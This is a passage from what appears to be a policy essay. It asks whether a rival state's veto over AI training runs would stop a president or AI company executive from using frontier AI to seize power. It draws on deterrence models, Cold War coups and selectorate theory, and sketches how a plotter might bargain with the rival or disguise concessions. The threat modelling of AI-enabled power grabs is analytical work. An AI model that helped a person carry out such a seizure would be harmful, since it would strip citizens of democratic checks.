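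Ellsberg used a similar threshold, the "critical risk", which is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He wanted to raise it so that a false alarm would not start a war. The designers of a veto would instead want the plotter's threshold to be low, so that a slight risk of refusal would deter him.

A plotter cannot easily be sure of the rival's decision. In the ordinary coup, the two sides of the rival's calculation differ by half a point, so a plotter who estimated the veto's harm to the rival at 8, when it was really 7, would expect consent and be refused. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, Ellsberg discusses threats that are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the threatener. One of his remedies is to leave the target unsure of what would be rational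 for the threatener.

The Spectator's *The great debate* (1970) applied the same reasoning to the defence of western Europe. Critics of American guarantees asked whether Washington would sacrifice Chicago for Bonn. The article conceded that it might not, but suggested asking instead whether the Russians could be certain enough of American weakness to take the risk.

A training veto deters a plotter much less than the threat of nuclear war does, however. Luebkemeier (2025) defines risk as probability multiplied by damage, so even a minuscule chance of nuclear war is a suicidal risk. If Beijing quietly turns down a training request that looked like any other, the plotter keeps his office and can try something else. L in the inequality is therefore close to zero, and he has little reason not to ask.

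The veto may still deny him the model, but it deters him only if asking is dangerous, for example because a refusal would expose the plot. Exposure could be very damaging. Chin and Wright know of only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand.

The threat also has to work before the plotter has won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a game-theoretic paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

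V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Let π be the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. If I is 10 and D is 100, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120 when π is 0.5, or 1,000 when π is 0.1. The paper argues that the AI race has no equivalent of retaliation, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. If that is right, a dictator who already had the winning system could ignore Beijing's threats.

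### A plotter who expects indifference

If the plotter puts r at zero, the rival's veto no longer affects his calculation. The president above would then have a 90% chance of success and need only 75%. He might put r at zero because the rival has ignored similar seizures elsewhere, or because he believes it would welcome the chaos. He might also ask the rival directly, and if they reach a secret deal before he moves, he no longer faces the uncertainty that would have deterred him.

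A rival's veto could work partly through the blocked country's own government. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. A president who feared losing his country's data centres would have one more reason to watch his generals and AI companies. In a self-coup, though, this check would depend on the president restraining himself.

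People who want to rely on the veto need more confidence in it than it takes to deter a plotter. Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, dispute a Cold War rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, that a 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviets but reassuring the allies took 95%. Americans deciding whether to relax their domestic protections because China held a key would be in the allies' position. A small chance of Chinese help might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it would be a poor reason to remove a domestic protection such as an inspector.

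### Would the agreement itself hold?

The veto exists only while both states keep to the agreement that created it. Aarne and Petrie model whether they would. Two states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development. Each can comply or secretly break the rules to get ahead, and once the other side detects a violation, both race. Aarne and Petrie value the continuing agreement at 1, and give a value of 0 both to losing the race and to a catastrophe that harms everyone. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement first if

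U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins.

They assume that states value winning at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. The agreement then holds unless a defector expects at least a 74% chance of winning (rounded to 75% in the main text). They think inspections could detect cheating quickly enough that a defector would be very unlikely to have such odds. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

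The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If states valued victory twice as highly as the status quo, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to tempt them. A high enough risk of catastrophe would make defection unattractive at any odds. By their inequality, that point is 1 − 1/U(W), or one third if U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/U(W), which is a mistake.)

Their model also gives a rough idea of how large c might be. Suppose the rival refused a training run over a domestic matter, the agreement collapsed, and the two sides then raced on equal terms. Each side's expected payoff would be 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the rival would lose about a third of what the agreement was worth to it. A government that valued the treaty highly would hesitate to give it up to protect another country's constitution.

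Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications, such as treating defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction and defection as all or nothing. They do not mention that they also treat each state as a single actor, an assumption that a coup contradicts. A president near the end of his last term may value permanent rule three times as highly as the status quo, whatever his country would prefer. With the same 10% risk of catastrophe, he would break the agreement if his chance of winning were above 37%, and he decides whether his country complies.

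The payoff model has the same weakness when applied to the rival, which it treats as one actor with one set of values. The officials who decide may care less about the long-term danger of a foreign dictator than their country should, and more about concessions that would benefit them personally.

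## What the rival gains or loses from the other side's turmoil or new ruler

The calculation above used invented values for how much a failed coup would benefit the rival (slightly) and how bad a new dictator with frontier AI would be for it (very). History gives some idea of what those values should be, though the evidence is mixed on whether turmoil helps or hurts a rival.

### Why a rival might welcome turmoil

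A country whose factions are fighting each other has less money and attention for competing abroad. *A Measure Short of War* (2025), by Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth, tells the history of governments that tried to benefit from this through what the book calls subversion. Oxford University Press's short introduction to the book, *Subversion* (2025), describes this as interfering in a rival's domestic affairs to undermine or manipulate it, and adds that statesmen of earlier ages would have recognised most of today's fears about it.

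In *Realism and great power subversion*, Wohlforth argues that great powers weigh what they would gain and lose by subverting each other. They do it relatively little while they are at peace and much more once they are at war, and they use subversion most often and most violently against weaker states. His cases come from Soviet and American conduct in the middle of the twentieth century, and he doubts that recent changes have made subversion central to great-power rivalry.

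Germany's help to Lenin fits this pattern, because Germany was already at war with Russia. In April 1917 the German government let Lenin cross its territory by train to return from exile in Switzerland, since both wanted Russia out of the war. Germany also sent money to his Bolshevik party, though historians disagree about how much it sent and how much the money mattered. In November the Bolsheviks overthrew a provisional government that was preparing elections, and in January 1918 they dissolved the newly elected assembly. In March they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave up land holding about a third of the old empire's population. Germany could then move troops to the western front.

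So Germany backed a usurper and got what it wanted, but only for about eight months. Soviet diplomats in Berlin helped finance German revolutionaries, and in November 1918 Germany expelled the ambassador, a few days before its monarchy fell. Lenin's government cancelled the treaty that month. German leaders had known from the start that Lenin hoped for a revolution in Germany too, but they took the risk because they needed relief in the east before American troops arrived in the west. A keyholder that thought it was losing the AI competition might take the same risk with a foreign plotter.

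Peacetime interference has been more modest. In 2016, Russian operators posing as Americans on Facebook promoted two opposing rallies outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. In 2024, Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, found Chinese-run accounts that posed as American voters and attacked candidates of both parties, though they mostly reached small audiences. These campaigns suggest that foreign governments see some value in American division, but they are little evidence of whether those governments would want an American dictator.

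A veto would also let a rival encourage turmoil with less risk of retaliation. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *A Measure Short of War* quotes Kastner and Wohlforth's definition of subversion as "hostile, unwanted action" inside a rival's borders. Approving a president's training run doesn't fit that definition, because the president asked for the approval and the rival would have given it in any ordinary month. Great powers at peace may hold back from subversion because a strong victim can retaliate, but the president's government would not retaliate for an approval it had requested. His opponents might want to if they later won.

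### Why turmoil in a nuclear state is frightening

American policy in 1991 is the best evidence that a rival does not always welcome the other side's collapse. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute at George Washington University, concluded from the documents that the US government tried all year to keep the Soviet Union together and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in office. Officials feared a break-up like Yugoslavia's, but with nuclear weapons. More than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons were outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Smaller tactical weapons were in 14 of the 15 republics, though the Americans did not yet know this.

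Washington had early notice of a Soviet coup plot in June 1991, when Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow, slipped the US ambassador, Jack Matlock, a note saying that hardliners were organising one. Matlock passed the warning to Gorbachev, who did not act on it. Matlock discusses the episode in Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011).

The coup came on 19 August 1991, the day before Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty giving the republics more autonomy. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya 2011) describes how KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and defence minister Dmitry Yazov held Gorbachev at his house in Crimea and announced that he was sick. Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of the Russian republic, led the resistance in Moscow.

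President George H. W. Bush cut short his holiday, suspended aid to the Soviet Union and urged allies to do the same. He said that the takeover violated the Soviet constitution and that "coups can fail", according to an Associated Press report from the time that WTOP (2021) republished. He spoke to Yeltsin by phone on each of the next two days. But Western leaders also said they expected Moscow to keep its arms control commitments, which was a message to the plotters too, in case they won.

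Three years later the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The Atlantic that Bush had secretly done much more, as summarised in Cockburn (1994), *US agents helped Yeltsin break coup*. The US National Security Agency could decrypt Kryuchkov's and Yazov's conversations on a supposedly secure line. Bush had the information passed to Yeltsin, who could then see which commanders supported the coup and which opposed it. The US embassy also sent a communications specialist to Yeltsin's office so that Yeltsin could contact wavering commanders without the plotters finding out.

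The agency objected strongly to the secret help because it would show the Soviet military that its best codes were useless. William Odom, a former head of the agency, called it "a terrible, terrible trade-off", although he accepted that some people would think it was worth making to save Yeltsin. According to Hersh, Bush also broke the law by not telling Congress, because he feared it would resist. Hersh relied at least partly on an official he did not name, so the secret help is less certain than the suspension of aid.

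If Hersh was right, a great power made a real sacrifice to defeat an unlawful seizure of power in its rival. But Bush had reasons that a keyholder might lack. Gorbachev was cutting arms and cooperating abroad, and the men who locked him up were hardliners, so Washington would have been helping its preferred leader even if the Soviet constitution had not existed. The case therefore offers only limited encouragement that Beijing would do the same for Americans. A more useful test would be whether a rival would help stop a usurper friendly to it, which the events of 1991 don't show.

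American help also depended on Soviet soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Key army units disobeyed the plotters, and Savranskaya calls the army's role decisive. The intercepts helped Yeltsin by showing which commanders were wavering. They would have been much less useful to him if the plotters had held a force of autonomous weapons that reliably obeyed them.

The failed coup hastened the Soviet break-up that Bush had wanted to avoid, and his advisers then argued about whether the break-up was bad. At a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said that a voluntary break-up was in America's interest because a divided enemy was a smaller threat. The secretary of state, James Baker, reminded him of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, later wrote that he had seen a benefit in several republics controlling the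 nuclear weapons, since any attack on the United States would then be smaller.

Bush took the cautious course. That month he offered Gorbachev large cuts in nuclear weapons, some of them unilateral, while Moscow still had a leader who could reciprocate. In October he told Gorbachev in Madrid that "we support the center and you personally". Senator Sam Nunn had gone to Moscow after the coup and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during his three days of detention. Gorbachev said "absolutely", but Nunn did not believe him. By the end of the year Congress had created a programme to help secure and remove the weapons.

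Washington still worked against Soviet power abroad. War on the Rocks' *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won* discusses the "predation theory" of the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson, who argues that a rising state will weaken a declining one further if the declining state can neither resist nor be useful against anyone else. On his account, American leaders did this in 1989 and 1990 by rolling back Soviet influence in central Europe. The two policies are compatible, since a rival can want the other state to be weak and still want someone in firm control of its missiles.

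That preference would help to stop some power grabs much more than others. A military faction that splits the army also splits the chain of command over nuclear weapons, which is what alarmed Nunn. A president who ignores the courts and cancels an election may keep control of every warhead, so a foreign government worried mainly about nuclear safety might see his self-coup as a change in domestic policy.

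The distinction affects the calculation above, where the rival narrowly declined to block an ordinary coup. The rival would have blocked the coup if it had expected no benefit from the chaos of a failed attempt. So a modest fear of loose nuclear weapons is enough to make the rival block a coup by a military faction, but the rival has less chaos to fear in a self-coup.

### The calls to General Li

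Beijing may have had its own scare in 2020. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October, just before the presidential election, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol. Because the first call came before the election, the calls don't prove that a constitutional crisis in Washington frightened the Chinese leadership.

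*General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, a memorandum Milley wrote for Congress, gives the clearest timeline. In August 2020, Chinese scholars worried that the Trump administration would provoke a conflict to win the election. In September, Chinese officers said their leaders feared the same thing, and state media speculated about an "October Surprise". On 21 October, foreign media reported that all five of China's regional military commands were on high alert. The next day, Defence Secretary Mark Esper directed Milley to call Li.

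The Chinese side asked for the January call on 31 December, six days before the riot, so Milley and Li would have spoken that month even if the transfer of power had gone smoothly. Milley told the Senate that intelligence had led US officials to believe the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that his task was to calm them (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). Eight people sat in on the October call and eleven on the January one.

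Other officials dispute that there was any scare. The Washington Times (2021) reported that John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, secretary of state Mike Pompeo and national security adviser Robert O'Brien all said they had seen no such intelligence. The newspaper suggested that the alarm rested on propaganda in Chinese state media, but it also reported that Esper had already opened a back channel to Beijing because of intelligence about Chinese fears. Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* also reported Esper's message, and one of its sources blamed the fears on conspiracy thinking and bad information. Most likely, some people in Beijing were worried, and senior officials in Washington disagreed about how seriously to take those fears.

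If so, they feared a leader who might start a war to stay in office. That gives a rival a reason to dislike a self-coup, at least while the outcome is in doubt. But the Chinese officers responded by raising their guard and asking for a phone call, and there is no sign that they tried to help either side in American politics. According to the book *Peril*, which TribLive quoted, Milley told Li in October that the American government was stable and that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. A plotter's generals could offer the same reassurance, and if Beijing believed it, much of this fear would go away.

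### How dangerous is a ruler without restraints?

Once the turmoil ends, the rival has to deal with whoever won. Political scientists have studied whether personalist dictators, who rule without any check from a party or an army, start more conflicts.

Jessica Weeks made the main argument in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), where she showed that insiders in some dictatorships can remove the leader. Many scholars had assumed that only voters in democracies could punish a leader for a foolish war. Civilian party elites tend to be sceptical about using force, while the officers behind a military junta are more inclined to it. In a personalist regime no one can reliably restrain or remove the ruler, and men who fight their way to sole power are often comfortable with violence.

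She sorted dictatorships by whether insiders could constrain the leader and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers, then compared how often each type started military disputes after the Second World War.

| Type of dictatorship | Who can restrain the leader? | Record of starting conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian party regime | Civilian elites | About the same as democracies |
| Military junta | Fellow officers | More than democracies |
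| Personalist ruler, civilian or military | Nobody reliably | More than democracies |

Later work found that revolutions often produce personalist dictatorships, and that those that do are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that end in other kinds of government. The finding is relevant here because these new rulers took power by force, as a plotter would.

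Harsh rulers may not cause the fighting, because countries in dangerous regions may be more likely both to fall under such rulers and to fight. Critics have raised this objection to the finding on military regimes, arguing that soldiers tend to govern where there are territorial threats. Most of the dictators in the data also ran small or middling states. A seizure of power in the United States or China would be far outside that range, so the research is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

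A personalist ruler with advanced AI could be worse than any of them, because an AI workforce would remove the last people who could refuse an order to attack. That workforce could also shorten the time between his decision and the attack, leaving the rival less warning than it had in October 2020.

He might also last much longer. Rivals of past dictators could wait for them to die or for their colleagues to overthrow them. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance might allow an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Some invented numbers show why a foreign government should care. Let *w* be the yearly chance that the ruler starts a war with the rival and *h* the yearly chance that he loses power. If both stay constant, the chance that he starts a war before he falls is roughly

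w / (w + h)

With *w* at 2% and *h* at 8%, that is 20%. If the ruler became twice as aggressive, it would rise to 33%. If AI instead cut his yearly chance of losing power to 1%, it would rise to 67%. So the rival might have more to fear from a fairly cautious dictator who could not be removed than from a reckless one who would soon lose power.

However, a ruler who has secured his power might be calmer than a usurper in his first year. In 2020 Beijing apparently feared what a president might do to win an election, but a ruler who has abolished elections doesn't need to impress voters. If he can also suppress every revolt, he has less use for a foreign enemy to distract his people. *w* would then fall over time, and the rival would be in most danger just after the seizure, when a training veto can no longer take away the model the ruler used.

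Nuclear weapons may also limit how much a rival could lose. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI at human level or above would not let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear arsenal in one strike. The task is extremely complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. A perfect missile defence would run into similar problems. If he is right, a foreign dictator could bully Beijing but could not safely invade China, so China's loss from letting him take power would be serious but not total.

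In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might take preventive action because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. The rival could therefore overestimate the danger from the new ruler, which would help protect the constitution of the country where he is plotting. It could equally underestimate the danger if its officials trusted their missiles too much.

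### Protection as a by-product

All these fears are at least as much about the ruler's AI as about how he came to power. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the strongest version of this point, distinguishing two kinds of advantage a state might get from AI. The smaller kind, which it calls subnuclear dominance, would let a state subdue its enemies with cyberweapons or new drones while nuclear deterrence still held. The larger kind, a strategic monopoly, would let a state reshape the world as it liked, because it could escape deterrence altogether, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down any missiles that survived a first strike.

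This reasoning applies whether or not the state holds elections. A lawful American president with a strategic monopoly would have China at his mercy and would answer only to American voters. The paper therefore predicts sabotage either way, from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. It also briefly mentions joint off-switches as a way to make the standoff more stable, and a rival's veto is one such switch.

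The prediction may be too confident. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Washington decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. States often tolerate things that frighten them when acting would be dangerous. But withholding a signature is much less dangerous than bombing a nuclear site, so a rival with a veto would probably act on a smaller fear than a rival that could only bomb.

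A rival that thinks like this will refuse any training run that threatens to put the other country far ahead. If the run happens to serve a coup, the refusal will stop the coup too, though the rival won't have intended this and may never know it.

| Who wants the run? | Would it put the country dangerously far ahead of the rival? | What the rival does | Effect on the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
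| A lawful government | Yes | Refuses | None, but the country loses a legitimate project |
| A lawful government | No | Consents | None |
| A plotter | Yes | Refuses | The plot loses its model |
| A plotter | No | Consents | The plot continues |

This kind of protection has a large advantage over the kind considered so far, because the rival only has to measure how large the training run is and how far it would move the frontier. Chips can provide much of that evidence. The rival does not need to identify a plot, so false alarms, the search for secret loyalties and the slow accumulation of suspicion no longer matter. Respectable reasons for each step would not help a president, since the rival would refuse even a respectable project of the same size.

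But the rival can let a power grab through, because it cares whether the plotter's AI is better than its own, while the plotter needs AI that is better than what his domestic opponents have. Suppose a president keeps to himself a model that is a year ahead of anything Congress, the courts, the press or the state governments can use, but only a month ahead of the best Chinese model. Beijing has little to fear from the extra month, so it approves the training run, even though the president will be a year ahead of his opponents at home.

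A successful arms agreement makes a rival less likely to block a power grab. If the United States and China advance together, as Plan A intends, each new American model arrives alongside a Chinese one of similar ability, so neither government has a reason to refuse the other's. A plotter in either country could then take sole control of a model that the rival country had approved and could match. In an unequal race, plotters in the leading country would at least alarm the other side, though the other side would also be slowing down the leading country's honest governments.

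The value of the by-product therefore depends on the level of AI capability at which the rival starts to refuse. If it refuses well below what a coup requires, the protection is strong, but everyone in the country gives up a great deal of useful AI. Some people want such a limit anyway because they fear losing control of AI, and for them the protection against a coup requires no further sacrifice. If the rival refuses only when its own survival looks threatened, a plotter has plenty of room, since an army of loyal robots could surround the White House without being able to find Chinese submarines.

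For the rest of the range, where the model would be enough for a coup but would not threaten the rival, protection depends on the rival caring who governs the other country. Research on personalist rulers gives it some reason to care, since an unchecked ruler is more likely to start a conflict and harder to remove, even if he is no further ahead in AI than his predecessor. That motive is much weaker than survival, and a small bribe or a slight hope of gaining from turmoil might outweigh it.

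### When the usurper runs a company

If an AI company seized power, the rival would know much less about the new ruler. Beijing has decades of experience with American presidents, and intelligence files on most of the generals and senators who might become one. An AI company's chief executive has no record in war or diplomacy. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence works only if dangerous AI stays with rational actors, and warns about extremist factions that obtain large numbers of chips. A foreign government could not be sure whether an executive who had just overthrown the US government was a rational actor or an extremist.

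Control of nuclear weapons would also be in doubt. The president's authority over them rests on law and on officers' habit of recognising him as commander-in-chief. A company executive has neither basis for authority, so his attempt to take power could produce the kind of divided command that American officials feared in the Soviet Union in 1991. If he already had better AI than the government, officials in Beijing might not know whom to contact.

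On the other hand, the usurper might be a weak ruler, and a rival could prefer him to a strong, elected American president. He would have no party, no popular mandate and perhaps no army beyond the machines his company controls. State governors and foreign allies might refuse to recognise him. If his data centres ran on chips that needed a Chinese code, he would depend on Beijing every time the code came up for renewal.

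Germany made a similar judgement about Lenin, who led a small party and needed peace on almost any terms. His dependence on Germany ended as soon as it lost the war in the west. An executive's dependence on the rival would end once he had chips that did not need the code, and he would have a country's industry and his own AI to help him make them. A rival that backed him because he was weak would be relying on its ability to keep him that way.

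Beijing also has more to gain from refusing the executive than from refusing a president. If it blocks an executive's run and the plot fails, the lawful president stays in office and owes China a favour. Cockburn wrote that Yeltsin was clearly grateful for American support. A president whose own plot Beijing blocks still commands the armed forces, and he knows who stopped him. So even a rival that feared both plotters equally would find it safer to refuse the executive.

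## Deals between the rival and an aspiring ruler

A plotter who needs a code held by the rival can try to bargain for it. A president planning a self-coup could offer the rival things that no lawful government would give up, such as an ally's security. The rival might prefer such a deal to refusing, since a refusal could leave an angry president in office. How much the president can offer depends largely on how many people at home he has to keep satisfied.

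### Why a ruler with few supporters is cheaper to buy

Political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed selectorate theory, which they popularised in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and so must keep the loyalty of their winning coalition, the people whose support they cannot do without. In a democracy, this is roughly the voters who make up the leader's majority. In a dictatorship, it may be a few hundred generals, security chiefs and party officials. The selectorate is the larger pool of people from which the leader could choose replacements for coalition members.

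A leader can spend money on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts, or on private rewards for his coalition. Suppose he has $10 billion. Divided among 50 million supporters, it comes to $200 each, which buys little loyalty, so he would do better to build roads. Divided among 1,000 supporters, it comes to $10 million each. He can buy their loyalty for less if the selectorate (the people from whom he could draw a coalition) is large, because each supporter knows that the leader could easily replace him and that a new leader might leave him out.

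The price of a concession to a foreign government also depends on how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose the foreign government wants a policy that would cost every citizen the equivalent of $1,000. A leader who needs 50 million supporters would have to pay them $50 billion in compensation, while one who needs 1,000 would have to pay $1 million and could keep anything the foreign government paid beyond that. The rest of the country would not be compensated for its losses.

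Researchers dispute how well the theory fits the data, partly because small coalitions and dictatorship usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. But the argument that such a ruler would make concessions more readily requires only that he can ignore most of the people he harms.

### A ruler who needs almost nobody

If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler might need the support of only the few people who control the AI, or of no one if he controls it himself. He could abandon an ally or give up a military base without compensating anyone, so he could offer the rival more than any lawful government could to win its favour.

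The aspiring ruler would also want less in return. Dictators have often sought foreign money to pay soldiers and party officials. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce has few such expenses, so a Chinese loan would do little for him. He would need the code for his chips, but only until he had the model he wanted or could make chips that needed no code.

The timing of a deal is awkward for both sides because the president needs the rival before the seizure, when Congress, the courts and the officer corps can still block much of what he promises. After the seizure, he can deliver almost anything but has much less need to.

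The number of people the plotter has to satisfy in the rival country matters too. If a handful of officials in Beijing decide whether to send the code, he can win them over with favours that do nothing for China as a whole. An American administration asked to help a faction in Beijing would answer to many more people, though they might still care more about trade or Taiwan than about how the Communist Party chooses its leaders.

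### Whether great powers prefer rulers they can deal with

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, applied this reasoning to military intervention. They argued that a leader who intervenes abroad cares most about the foreign policies that help him survive politically at home. American voters, for example, may want another country to stop sheltering terrorists, and most care less about how it chooses its government. Autocrats can adopt unpopular policies more easily than elected leaders can, so even a democracy has some reason to leave a cooperative autocrat in power.

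One study compared countries that had experienced foreign military intervention since the Second World War with countries that had not. It found that intervention did little to promote democracy and often eroded it. In a 2004 article for the Hoover Institution, the same researchers counted more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the war. Only one of those countries, Colombia, became a full and stable democracy within ten years. Research on the Cold War found that American and Soviet interventions each lowered democracy by around a third over the following five years.

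Great powers tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble, and some of those countries would have become less democratic anyway. A keyholder also has an easier choice than an invader, since it can help the plotter by approving a routine request. But in both cases, a foreign government choosing between two rulers will probably look first at what each would do for it.

An autocratic keyholder may also prefer autocracy for its own sake. Bader argues in *China, Autocratic Cooperation and Autocratic Survival* that autocracies rely on private rewards to keep their elites loyal and should therefore prefer other states to be autocratic too. Two small groups of insiders can make exclusive deals that benefit both, while an elected government has to justify its deals to the public. Lending by international banks under autocratic control fits this pattern. Since the mid-2000s, these banks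 have directed money to authoritarian governments facing threats to their rule, and researchers found no sign that they did the same to stabilise democracies.

Political scientists who studied the countries around Russia and China argue that an autocratic regional power should, other things being equal, want its neighbours to be autocracies, but that it cares even more about their stability, and regime change is rarely stable. Beijing might therefore be happy to deal with an American autocrat who was securely in power and still dislike the upheaval that put him there. It would have much less reason to object if AI made the seizure quick and bloodless. However, the research is about neighbours weaker than the regional power, and an autocrat in Washington would be much more dangerous to China than one in a small state on its border.

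### Moscow, 1993

In 1991 the US government opposed the hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev, a Soviet leader it liked. Two years later it had to decide how to respond when Boris Yeltsin, a Russian president it was friendly with, was breaking his country's constitution.

By 1993 Boris Yeltsin was president of an independent Russia and ruled largely by decree, while the parliament, the Supreme Soviet, blocked most of his initiatives. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that he sent his foreign minister to tell four Western ambassadors that he intended to dissolve the parliament. On 21 September 1993 he issued the decree, which also set new elections for December. The chairman of the Constitutional Court declared it unconstitutional.

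President Bill Clinton phoned Yeltsin that day. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1993) for 21 September, Clinton said he wanted to support Yeltsin publicly and asked whether the army and security services were on his side. Yeltsin said they were and that he expected no bloodshed. Clinton told him that the Senate would act that week on a $2.5 billion aid package for Russia and other former Soviet states. He asked Yeltsin to confirm in public that the elections would be free and fair, and raised reports that opposition leaders could not reach the press. Yeltsin denied the reports and promised that economic reform would now go much faster.

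On 3 October opponents of Yeltsin turned violent, and the next day his tanks shelled the parliament building. Estimates of the death toll run into the hundreds. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1993) for 5 October shows Clinton congratulating Yeltsin: "you did everything exactly as you had to". Clinton asked about the election timetable, aid for the regions, the closed newspapers and the jailed opposition leaders, but not about how many civilians had died.

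Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, later told him in a memo that Yeltsin had never answered the question about newspapers. Yeltsin had said only that there would be no restrictions on the elections, and his interpreter had translated this as no restrictions on the press. Many opposition papers were banned. Clinton wrote on the memo that it had not been the time to raise the issue. Later in October, his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, met Yeltsin and praised his "superb handling" of the crisis.

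Washington wanted economic reform and a cooperative partner. Yeltsin was helping to bring Soviet nuclear weapons back from Ukraine, preparing to withdraw troops from the Baltic states and promising to pressure the Serbs over Yugoslavia. History News Network's *Bill Clinton's friendship with Boris Yeltsin was sincere, documents show* concludes from records of the two presidents' conversations that Clinton put Russian stability and market reform ahead of democracy.

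The documents don't show an explicit bargain. The House passed the aid package before Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, and Clinton used the Senate vote as an argument for fair elections. Clinton also had reasons to see Yeltsin as more democratic than his opponents. Yeltsin had won a presidential election, and the US ambassador, Thomas Pickering, thought that Yeltsin's defeat could lead to a communist return and a long civil conflict.

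But Russians had also elected the Supreme Soviet, in a 1990 vote that the West had praised. James Collins, a senior diplomat at the US embassy, warned that Yeltsin's "half-baked" new constitution gave most of the power to the president. His concerns did not change American policy. Voters narrowly approved the constitution in December 1993, and many Russian democrats now see that autumn as the point when their country turned towards autocracy.

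Clinton's enthusiastic support for Yeltsin in 1993 shows how a great power responded to a usurper who was useful to it, which the 1991 case could not show. The comparison with a US–China veto is loose, because Russia was a weakened country seeking American aid, and Clinton could offer praise and money but could not have disabled Yeltsin's tanks. A keyholder with that ability could support a useful president simply by not using it.

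### What the two sides could trade

Beijing would offer its consent and its silence about the plot. An American president could offer several things in return, which differ in whether he could deliver them before seizing power and whether he could take them back afterwards.

| What the president could offer | Could he deliver it before the seizure? | Could he take it back later? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker support for Taiwan or other allies | Partly, for example by delaying arms sales | Yes, unless Beijing has already acted on it |
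| Relief from tariffs and sanctions | Often | Yes, easily |
| More advanced AI chips | Yes, by granting export licences | He could stop new shipments but could hardly recover old ones |
| A copy of a frontier AI model | Yes, if he can obtain the files | No, although the model would soon be out of date |
| Silence about abuses in China | Yes | Yes |

Access to chips may be the easiest concession for an aspiring ruler to disguise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American licensing rules that would keep shipments of certain advanced chips to China below 50% of equivalent shipments to users in the US. Exporters must also identify the final users, which the institute considers very difficult inside China. A president could relax these rules months before a self-coup, and the change would look like trade policy.

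Beijing might not offer much in return for chips, however. The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that Chinese companies are adapting to the shortage. DeepSeek, for example, released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, so more chips would still have some value to Beijing. A change in American policy on Taiwan would probably be worth more, but it would attract much more attention in Congress.

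Silence is the easiest thing for a rival to offer, and governments already offer it without getting anything in return. When China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, the White House called it a matter for China to decide. A Chinese faction seeking an American code could offer restraint over Taiwan or reliable access to rare earth metals, whose supply China dominates.

The head of an AI company cannot lift tariffs or abandon allies, but he can offer technology. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies mostly decide for themselves, case by case, who gets access to their frontier models. An executive planning to seize power through his company could offer Beijing early access to a model, or a copy of it. Handing over the model would probably be a crime, and Beijing could later use the evidence to control him.

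Beijing could also give that evidence to the president and ask for a favour in return. The executive therefore has to offer Beijing more than the president's gratitude is worth, and Plan A would leave him with less to offer. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan's public training logs would help other companies catch up with the leaders. Beijing would have little reason to make a deal for a model that Chinese companies could already match.

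### Would the ruler keep his promise?

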